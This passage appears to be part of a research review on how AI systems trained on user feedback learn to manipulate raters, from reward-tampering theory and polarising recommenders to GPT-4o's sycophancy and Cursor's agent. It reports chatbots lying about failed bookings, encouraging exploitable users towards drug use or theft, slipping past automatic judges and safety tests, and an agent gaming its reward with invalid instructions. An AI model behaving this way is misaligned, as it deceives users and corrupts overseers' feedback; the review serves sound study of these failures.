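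The advice experiments give some evidence against this reading. Participants became more certain that they were right, which people who only wanted comfort would have no need to do. Cheng and colleagues also report that participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way, so they seem to have taken its approval for an independent assessment. Warm replies didn't earn clearly higher quality ratings than neutral ones, as they should have if people wanted warmth. That comparison is of limited use, though, because the warm replies were only more casual and friendly, and a friendly reply could still condemn the reader.

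Researchers could better separate the two explanations by asking people before the conversation whether they want support or an honest opinion. If approval reflects a wish for support, agreeable answers should get higher ratings mainly from people who ask for support. If people who ask for an honest opinion also rate flattery higher, they are approving of something other than what they requested.

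Researchers could also tell participants after the first rating that the chatbot had been instructed to agree with them, then ask for a second rating. Participants can still feel at least some of the comfort after learning this, but an opinion that seemed independent loses its value. In the live experiment, participants learned about the instructions only after they had given their ratings.

The most useful addition would be a reply that acknowledges the person's feelings without judging who was right. If people rated it as highly as an approving reply, a company could offer support without telling users they had done nothing wrong. Such a reply is hard to write, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as a sign that the chatbot was on their side.

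## Systems that learn to influence their raters, 2019 to 2024

The people who rated flattering advice highly already liked it, but a system that the same people rate repeatedly can also raise its score by changing what they will approve of next. A news feed that makes a reader angrier may earn more likes for angry articles later, and a chatbot that makes a user dependent may get more thumbs-up. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because an optimiser that counts reward over time will favour outputs that change users if those outputs bring in more reward.

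The feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues simulated also changed users' interests, but only as a side effect of showing people what they liked. From 2019 on, researchers worked out when changing users' interests would increase a system's reward, and later trained systems to see whether they would learn to do this.

### Altering the source of the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give a general account of the problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They say a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises the reward it observes. To find such goals, they draw a diagram with an arrow wherever one thing influences another, then trace the paths from the system's actions to its reward. On the intended path, a chatbot gives good advice, the user is better off, and the reward rises. If another path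 runs through the feedback that trains the reward, the system may be able to raise its reward by influencing that feedback, which researchers call feedback tampering. Tampering can raise the reward only if such a path exists, but the path doesn't guarantee that it will.

Their running example is a program that should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area on a small grid. Its reward is

a · (diamonds in the goal area) + b · (rocks in the goal area)

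The right values are a = 1 and b = −1, but the program starts with them swapped. Visiting a square that stands for the user corrects both values. Two other squares let the program flip the values itself. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, although the intended reward is 0.

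One remedy is to have the program evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But a program that predicts how a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks, because the corrected behaviour would score lower under its current reward function. If the program instead plans as if its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or alter the values, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

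Another remedy treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants. The system then gains nothing by corrupting the feedback, provided it recognises the corruption. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify how feedback relates to wants, and that the usual assumption of a roughly rational user doesn't describe feedback the system has tampered with. A chatbot that took a manipulated thumbs-up for an honest one would misjudge what the user wants. They also consider using the feedback the user would have given if the system had followed some fixed, harmless policy. This avoids having to model corrupted feedback, but the system must then predict how the user would have responded in a situation that never happened.

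### Short-sighted training is not a sure protection

A simpler safeguard is to reward each output only for its immediate effect. A system trained this way gets no credit for changing users now to please them later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how well this works. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users. It can also become more accurate by changing users' interests, or the mix of people who use the service, so that clicks are easier to predict. Such shifts are sometimes good, as when a collision alarm prompts a driver to brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

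In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Suppose each has mean 0 and variance 1. If the program can't influence the numbers, its best prediction is 0 for both, which gives an average squared error of 1 each, or 2 in total. But the test includes a loophole that makes one number exactly 0 in the next round if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the other. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's error and removes 1 from the next round's, so always making it lowers the average total error to about 1.25.

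Programs with ordinary training almost never found the loophole. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often learned to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later, although every copy still trained only on its immediate error. Copies that had used the loophole in the previous round were performing well in the current one, so the selection favored them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed a similar test in three of five runs without this selection, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

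They then simulated a news service in which showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so tests on weaker systems would not have revealed it.

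As a remedy, the researchers rotated the copies among separate environments, so that when one copy changed its users, another copy got the benefit. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation. A company that runs several versions of a service and keeps the ones with the best ratings is also selecting among copies, even if it trains each version only on immediate votes.

### A recommender that polarises its users

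In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue that the remedies for the rocks-and-diamonds program don't transfer easily to services with human users. That program altered its reward formula, but a recommender's formula can stay the same, at one point per click or like, while the person clicking changes. Several of the remedies also assume that the user's true preferences don't influence what the system observes next. This assumption fails for a recommender because it observes clicks, which necessarily depend on those preferences.

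Kasirzadeh and Evans call this problem user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend had recommendations not affected users' preferences. The definition doesn't require attributing intent to the recommender.

To see whether a standard algorithm would do this, they trained a Q-learning recommender to choose 30 political articles for each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Their "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users click more often on articles from their own side, up to a rate of 75%. For left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly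 right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, before switching to left-wing ones. It tampered with the preferences of every type of user except the centrist.

Tampering can increase the total number of clicks. Without it, 30 left-wing articles bring an average of 12 clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the click rate to 75%. Those eight bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

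Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, which they describe as greatly simplified, so their result shows only what the algorithm learns when the effect exists. Evidence from real feeds suggests that changes in exposure often have small effects on political attitudes. But even a small effect can increase total clicks if the service keeps its users long enough. Showing eight unpopular articles loses 2.4 clicks. In a session of 30 articles, the later click rate must rise by 11 percentage points to make up for that loss. Over 300 articles, a rise of less than one point is enough.

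### Penalising changes in preference

If a system can earn more reward by changing its users, a company could try to predict the change before deployment and penalize the system for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a model of users on records of what they saw and chose. The model infers how each person's preferences developed, then simulates how they would develop under a new recommender.

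The company also needs a standard for which changes to penalise. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines that they consider fairly safe: the preferences a user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The recommender then maximises

value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value under random recommendations

where every term refers to the items the user actually chose. The third term values them by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced.

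The simulated users drift towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. They also choose more predictably when they have certain preferences, so shifting them towards those preferences increases engagement. The table gives the average value of the items chosen over a session. The short-term recommenders consider only the next choice, while the long-term ones consider the whole session.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
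|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scored best when measured only by how much users liked the items they got. The same items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both baselines, and engagement fell by about 30%.

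A real company wouldn't know the true rules by which preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with recommenders trained on the learned user model. Under the true rules, the three values summed to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model overestimated the total for the unpenalized recommender trained on the true rules, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but it ranked the recommenders in the right order.

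The experiment's design explains part of this success. The researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the same sum they used to evaluate them, and they built an environment that rewarded manipulation. The method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since nobody observes preferences directly. When the researchers tested the method with a wrong assumption, its estimates were still fairly accurate, but real users' preferences also depend on friends, events and beliefs that a recommender's records don't contain.

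### Which preferences should count

Under either baseline, the penalty can treat a newly developed taste in music like manipulation. The listener has moved away from their initial preferences, and random recommendations might never have led them to the new music. But a company that doesn't measure change against some baseline has no grounds for objecting to manipulation.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and four co-authors formalize the question by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the user's reward function can vary over time and the system's actions can change it. The same event can then have a different value under the user's current reward function than under the one they will have next year.

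Suppose a service can go on showing someone cooking videos or gradually interest them in gambling videos. The person originally values the cooking videos at 5 and the gambling videos at −5. Once their preferences have changed, they value cooking at 0 and gambling at 8. A system trained on current votes scores each video roughly by the preferences the person has while watching it, so it would favour gambling by 8 to 5, even though the person originally preferred cooking.

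If the example involved classical music instead of gambling, with the same numbers, many people would welcome the change in preferences. A rule that uses only the numbers can't permit the music and forbid the gambling, because the numbers are the same in both cases. A rule that accepts a change only if it is good according to both the old and the new preferences would forbid both, and would also forbid much of education.

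Carroll and his co-authors compared eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and found that each either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Choosing a baseline is therefore partly a judgement about which influences are legitimate. Collecting more votes can't settle it, because influence also changes the votes.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

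These experiments all used recommenders or toy programs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to influence its raters when trained on feedback similar to thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They used KTO, which learns from answers individually marked as approved or disapproved, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

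A second language model played the users and, after each answer, rated the chatbot from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 different openings, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice.

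| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage them and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | A booking that seemed to have worked | To hide the failure or talk them out of booking |
| Advice on actions | Conversations in which they took a risk and enjoyed it | To leave out drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
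| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first version of the experiment, all users gave exploitable feedback of this kind. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. The training only sampled answers at random and reinforced the ones with the best ratings, but this was enough to overcome the earlier safety training without any special search for harmful strategies.

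The booking setting comes closest to an ordinary commercial service. The chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table with a software tool, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. A user who believes a false confirmation will discover the truth only after giving the rating.

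Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming, which means getting positive feedback by influencing or deceiving the person who gives it. They avoid the word "tampering" because the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had, such as not noticing errors, and didn't need to change their lasting preferences.

### Singling out the users who can be exploited

The researchers mixed two types of simulated user in the therapy setting, because it isn't plausible that everyone in a conversation about addiction would reward encouragement. Ordinary users rated sound advice highly, while exploitable users rated encouragement highly. The chatbot had notes on each user, which for exploitable users included traits such as being gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

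Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave normally with the others. If, for example, ordinary users rated sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while exploitable users rated them 4 and 9, respectively, the chatbot would get the highest ratings by encouraging only the exploitable users.

| Policy | Average rating when 2% of users are exploitable |
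|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for exploitable users only | 8.02 |

Targeting gives the highest average, but the improvement over sound advice is only 0.1. A company that watched average satisfaction would see nothing unusual.

Training on the extremes can give such a small group a large influence. If exploitable users, who are 2% of all users, gave the highest ratings, they could make up 32% of the top sixteenth. Real votes could have a similar effect if vulnerable people vote more often than others. If 2% of users voted ten times as often as everyone else, they would cast 17% of the votes.

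One chatbot was trained with users of whom 10% were exploitable. In one comparison, two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked it whether to take some to get through a week of work. Their messages were identical, and their notes differed only in two character traits. The chatbot told the dependent version to take the drug and encouraged the other to stay off it.

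One could object that a note calling a user gullible practically tells the chatbot whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues tested this by changing or removing the clue:

| Clue to the user's type | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the user's message, no notes | Learned faster than with the original notes |
| Faint hints in the user's message, no notes | Difficult after one turn of conversation, easy after two |
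| None at the start, only the user's later replies | Harmful in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with others |
| Notes in which exploitable users like red and others like blue | Learned faster than with the original notes |

The word "gullible" was therefore unnecessary, and may even have slowed learning by making the model more careful. But half the users in these tests were exploitable, not 2%. With the invented ratings, encouragement gains 5 points from an exploitable user and loses 6 from an ordinary one, so it raises the expected rating only when the odds that a user is exploitable are above 1.2 to 1. If half of all users are exploitable, a clue has to be only slightly more than 1.2 times as common among them as among ordinary users, but if 2% are, it has to be about 59 times as common. A favourite colour that perfectly separates the two types would still work, but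 a faint hint in someone's wording probably wouldn't. The tests show that the clue can be arbitrary, but not that a weak clue is enough to single out a small minority.

### Safety data and automatic judges

In every round, the researchers mixed in examples from two public data sets of human judgements about helpful and safe answers, to continue safety training alongside the user feedback. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The general examples didn't necessarily conflict with the users' ratings, because a chatbot can refuse dangerous requests from strangers and still encourage users whose notes mark them as dependent.

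They also had GPT-4o-mini judge every conversation before training and discard the harmful ones, whatever their rating. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of bad behaviour. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best in all four settings.

Filtering out one harmful behaviour can leave another with the best rating. In the booking setting, the judge reliably caught false confirmations, and the chatbot stopped giving them, but it still didn't report the error. It learned to steer users away from booking, which kept its ratings up and passed the judge, even though the researchers had given the judge full access to the error messages and told it that hiding an error from the user counts as deception.

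This failure had a different cause from the one in therapy talk. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, so harmful conversations stayed in the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained, which looked largely harmless. A better judge would help in the booking and advice settings. In the therapy and politics settings, a company might also have to reject encouragement that seems acceptable in any single conversation.

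### Why standard tests missed it

The trained chatbots often did about as well on public safety tests as the original model. Williams and colleagues used a test that counts toxic sentence completions and two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answers or its feedback to suit the user. Scores changed little even when all users had been exploitable. When 2% of users in therapy conversations were exploitable, scores no longer differed from the original model's. Chatbots that had also received safety data sometimes scored better than before, but they were still harmful to the users they had learned to target.

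The harmful behaviour spread beyond the exact situations used in training. For example, a chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied about failed bookings. The tests missed this behaviour because they consist of quiz questions or requests for feedback on poems, which contain few of the cues that trigger it. In this respect, a targeted chatbot resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and that only a particular trigger activates. The targeted chatbot's behaviour arose without an attacker, and its trigger is a description of a vulnerable person.

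A company could do better by testing conversations like those in its own training data. If 2% of users are exploitable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 of theirs, and a judge model could flag overt encouragement in those conversations. Outsiders can't run this check without the company's data. The same judge models also often missed the subtle steering in the booking and advice settings.

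The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. It usually justified harmful advice by claiming it was for the user's own good, sometimes misreading what the user had written. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. These explanations are weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers, because earlier work had shown that such explanations can be inaccurate, and the researchers had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed ones. They do suggest that a company shouldn't expect to find the problem by reading the model's explanations.

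### How far the experiment carries over

No real users took part, and in three of the four settings Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the rater and the starting point for the chatbot. Some of what the chatbot learned may therefore have been suited to how that one model rates. The scenarios also rewarded bad behaviour by design. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took risks on the chatbot's advice had a good time. Williams and colleagues concede that both features are unrealistic, and say they wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge, not how often it would.

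The simulation's conclusion is therefore that ordinary training on votes can teach a chatbot to single out users who reward harmful answers, if such users exist and the chatbot can identify them. There is separate evidence that some users do reward harmful answers. Claude users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. Wen and colleagues showed, with human evaluators, that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Neither study tested the simulation's most distinctive claim, that a chatbot would learn to treat vulnerable people differently.

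Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, and a simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results more slowly. These models are all small, and the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would resist harmful training better or be better at recognising which users to target.

The results from Williams and colleagues also give little support to the earlier theory about systems changing users over time. Most of that theory predicts more manipulation when a system plans further ahead. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method, which is plausible but untested. Their models exploited users' existing weaknesses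 within a short conversation, whereas the recommender in the polarisation experiment changed its users first and benefited later.

The experiment identifies a risk that is greater with users than with paid annotators. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. With a user, it may have stored notes, earlier conversations and the user's own description of a problem, so it could learn tactics that work on particular kinds of users. Removing the notes would remove only some of these cues, since the chatbots in the simulation could also recognize many exploitable users by how they replied.

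## User votes in the training of deployed chatbots, 2023 to 2026

The simulations of vulnerable users don't show what happens when a company trains a chatbot on real users' reactions. Several companies have tried this, and there are strong reasons for doing so. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that training on comparisons means paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of responses for every system. Ordinary use of their app had given them 50 million labelled conversation fragments. Han and colleagues add that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the chatbot's users.

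Users rarely react to messages, but a large service has enough messages to collect many reactions anyway. The training set for Meta's heart classifier contained 100,000 hearts. At one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages, and few companies could afford to pay people to label them all.

Reactions to single answers also train a reward model almost as well as comparisons, if the judgements are equally good. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. The labels came from annotators who had carefully compared two answers, so the experiment tested the format of user votes but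 not their quality.

Users' reactions to the Meta AI chatbot also correlated with whether they kept using it, which suggests that the reactions aren't random. Users whose rate of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down, 7% lower. These are only correlations, since people who like a chatbot will both praise it and come back.

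### A companion chatbot tuned for engagement

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues wanted its users to talk longer and return more often. They trained reward models on three signals: whether the user sent another message, whether the user pressed a button to get a different answer, and star ratings from one to four. The chatbot used these models for best-of-n sampling, generating four candidate replies and sending the one with the highest score.

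A thirty-day experiment compared reward models trained on the first two signals with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Asking for another answer is close to a downvote. Optimising for fewer such requests brought back twice as many extra users as optimising for longer conversations, so even two measures of engagement can favour different answers. In shorter experiments, the researchers lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

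Training reward models on star ratings lengthened conversations much less than training them to predict whether the user would continue. A reward model that predicted whether an answer would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Users gave four stars, the top mark, in 84.3% of ratings, so that mark did little to identify especially good answers. But the researchers judged the rating-based models by conversation length, which puts ratings at a disadvantage because a user who got a satisfying answer, gave it four stars and left would count as a failure.

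None of these measures distinguishes a user who enjoys the companion from one who has come to depend on it, because both talk for a long time and return.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues applied the idea to a general-purpose assistant. They first checked that their classifier could predict hearts. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes those versions had produced in how often real users gave hearts.

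This result is impressive, but nobody had optimised those ten versions for hearts, so it doesn't show how reliable the classifier would be under optimisation. The researchers also found that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and expected it to improve only tone and style.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

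| Weight on hearts | Messages with a heart | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger one. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is greater. The smaller increase might not be statistically significant if the calculation accounted for this.

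Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons and its scale has no natural zero. The absolute differences are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56%, if the gap were the same on every prompt. The loss is therefore modest for any one answer, but it affects every user, while the gain is 280 extra hearts per million messages. The share of unsafe answers to the safety test prompts also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.8% and 12.7%.

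The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They didn't get longer, because the researchers had made sure that the classifier's scores depended little on length, the best-known shortcut to a higher score. The policy learned to use farewells as a shortcut instead.

### Why saying goodbye paid

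In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since both tend to come at the end of a pleasant conversation. The classifier learned only that farewells and hearts occur together, and the policy could produce a farewell at any point in a conversation.

When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn. This happened most often when a message contained no clear request. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, but in one of their samples that version answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat was and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original chatbot did.

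Farewells can directly account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" receive hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% lifts the overall rate by about 2%, far less than the 28% increase. The warmer tone probably explains more of it.

Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate of hearts, because the experiment counted hearts per message and a chatbot that says goodbye early may end conversations sooner. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain ten replies each and receive ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. If farewells cut each conversation to eight replies and the number of hearts stays the same, the rate rises to 0.125%, even though users like the chatbot no better than before. Counting hearts per conversation would rule this out.

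The training method also did little to discourage needless farewells. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so on the prompts for the heart reward, no helpfulness score penalised a pointless goodbye. Only the KL penalty and the training on other prompts worked against it. Han and colleagues propose optimising for hearts only among answers that also score high on helpfulness, which is a form of the constrained optimisation described earlier.

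Suppose a user types gibberish and the chatbot drafts two replies. "Bye, sending love!" has a 6% predicted chance of a heart and a helpfulness score of 0.2, while "I didn't catch that, could you rephrase?" has a 1% chance and a score of 1.4. The farewell wins if only hearts count, but a minimum helpfulness score of 1 would rule it out. If the user had written "thanks, good night", the farewell would presumably pass the minimum and could still get a heart. The researchers left the minimum score to future work, and it depends on the helpfulness model recognising a misplaced goodbye.

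### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In a shorter post a few days before that one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

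According to the longer post, engineers usually test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among others. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also added to it in some cases.

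Changes that look harmless separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose a candid answer earns 1 point more total reward than a flattering one, and three changes reduce this lead by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The candid answer would stay ahead after any one of these changes, but after all three the flattering answer would lead by 0.1.

OpenAI published no ablation (an experiment that removes one change at a time to measure its effect), so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Even an ablation might not give a single figure for the votes' share. In the example, removing any one of the three changes, even the smallest, makes the candid answer rank first again, so the sycophancy required all three.

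It is also unclear how new the use of votes was. In the first post, OpenAI describes thumbs data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it presents the reward signal as an addition. The company may have used votes differently before, for example to choose training examples, but it does not explain this in either post.

OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. The offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which gave the new model to a small random group of users. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. It had therefore used votes both to train the model and to judge whether the model had improved, so a model that had learned to flatter would pass the A/B test more easily.

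The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process had no test for it, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

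By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and explain known limitations when it updates a model. It said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback, and give users more control over the chatbot's personality.

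OpenAI does not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs. The change to long-term satisfaction could help with advice that people come to regret, but that depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it counted return visits, it would be optimising the same thing as Chai. If it asked people again later, some people who had adopted a false belief would still approve, as the thumbs data from Claude suggest.

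### User signals in a smaller role

Meta also runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and trained fifteen successive models for them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, most of which took place while Meta was also experimenting with hearts. Like Chai, Meta aimed for engagement, but it took most of the reward from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. The researchers explain that user signals stay noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they can control the quality and mix of annotators' comparisons.

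Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only two, thumbs-up and whether the user continues the conversation, and only to select the best of several sampled answers for fine-tuning. The classifiers can therefore favour one existing answer over another, but no policy is trained against them to find answers that exploit their errors. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

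Relying on annotators didn't prevent over-optimisation. The reward model scored the twelfth model's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. When Meta released the model, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the kind of user conversations on which they had trained the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, stay below 65%, and treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. Seven of the eight models released to the public still increased engagement, as Meta intended, but these measures don't show whether users benefited.

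Cursor, which makes a code editor, has instead given user reactions a central role. It retrains its coding agent on users' responses as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Most of this feedback is implicit, such as whether users keep the agent's edits, but complaints in follow-up messages also count. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%.

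The agent also learned two ways to cheat. One involved the instructions it issues to read files or run commands, which must follow a fixed format. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid instruction, so the agent learned to issue invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A discarded example scores 0, so the agent does better by issuing an invalid instruction. This is an unusual form of selection bias, because the agent's own behavior determined which of its failures went unrecorded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid instructions as failures.

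The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited how often the agent did it, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent fails them, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is plausible for code, which the user can run. The argument is much weaker for advice about a quarrel, where the user may never discover that the answer was bad and a flattering reply prompts no complaint. Both hacks that Cursor describes left visible traces, in broken instructions and missing edits, whereas a hack that users liked would look like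 an improvement.

### Learning from what users write

Users also judge answers in words, by praising them, correcting them or repeating a request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) call all of this implicit feedback, though a written correction is explicit by this report's definition. Such feedback is far more common than votes. The user's second message contained feedback, mostly negative, in 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models.

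Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that users often praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request. In a second collection, LMSYS, some users praised the model to coax it into harmful tasks. A company that trained on such praise would reward the failures that safety training tries to prevent.

The researchers therefore focused on criticism. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers to the prompts, either with or without the user's criticism as input, and fine-tuned small models on the results. The table shows the results for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench consists of short questions, and WildBench of longer, more complex requests.

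| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
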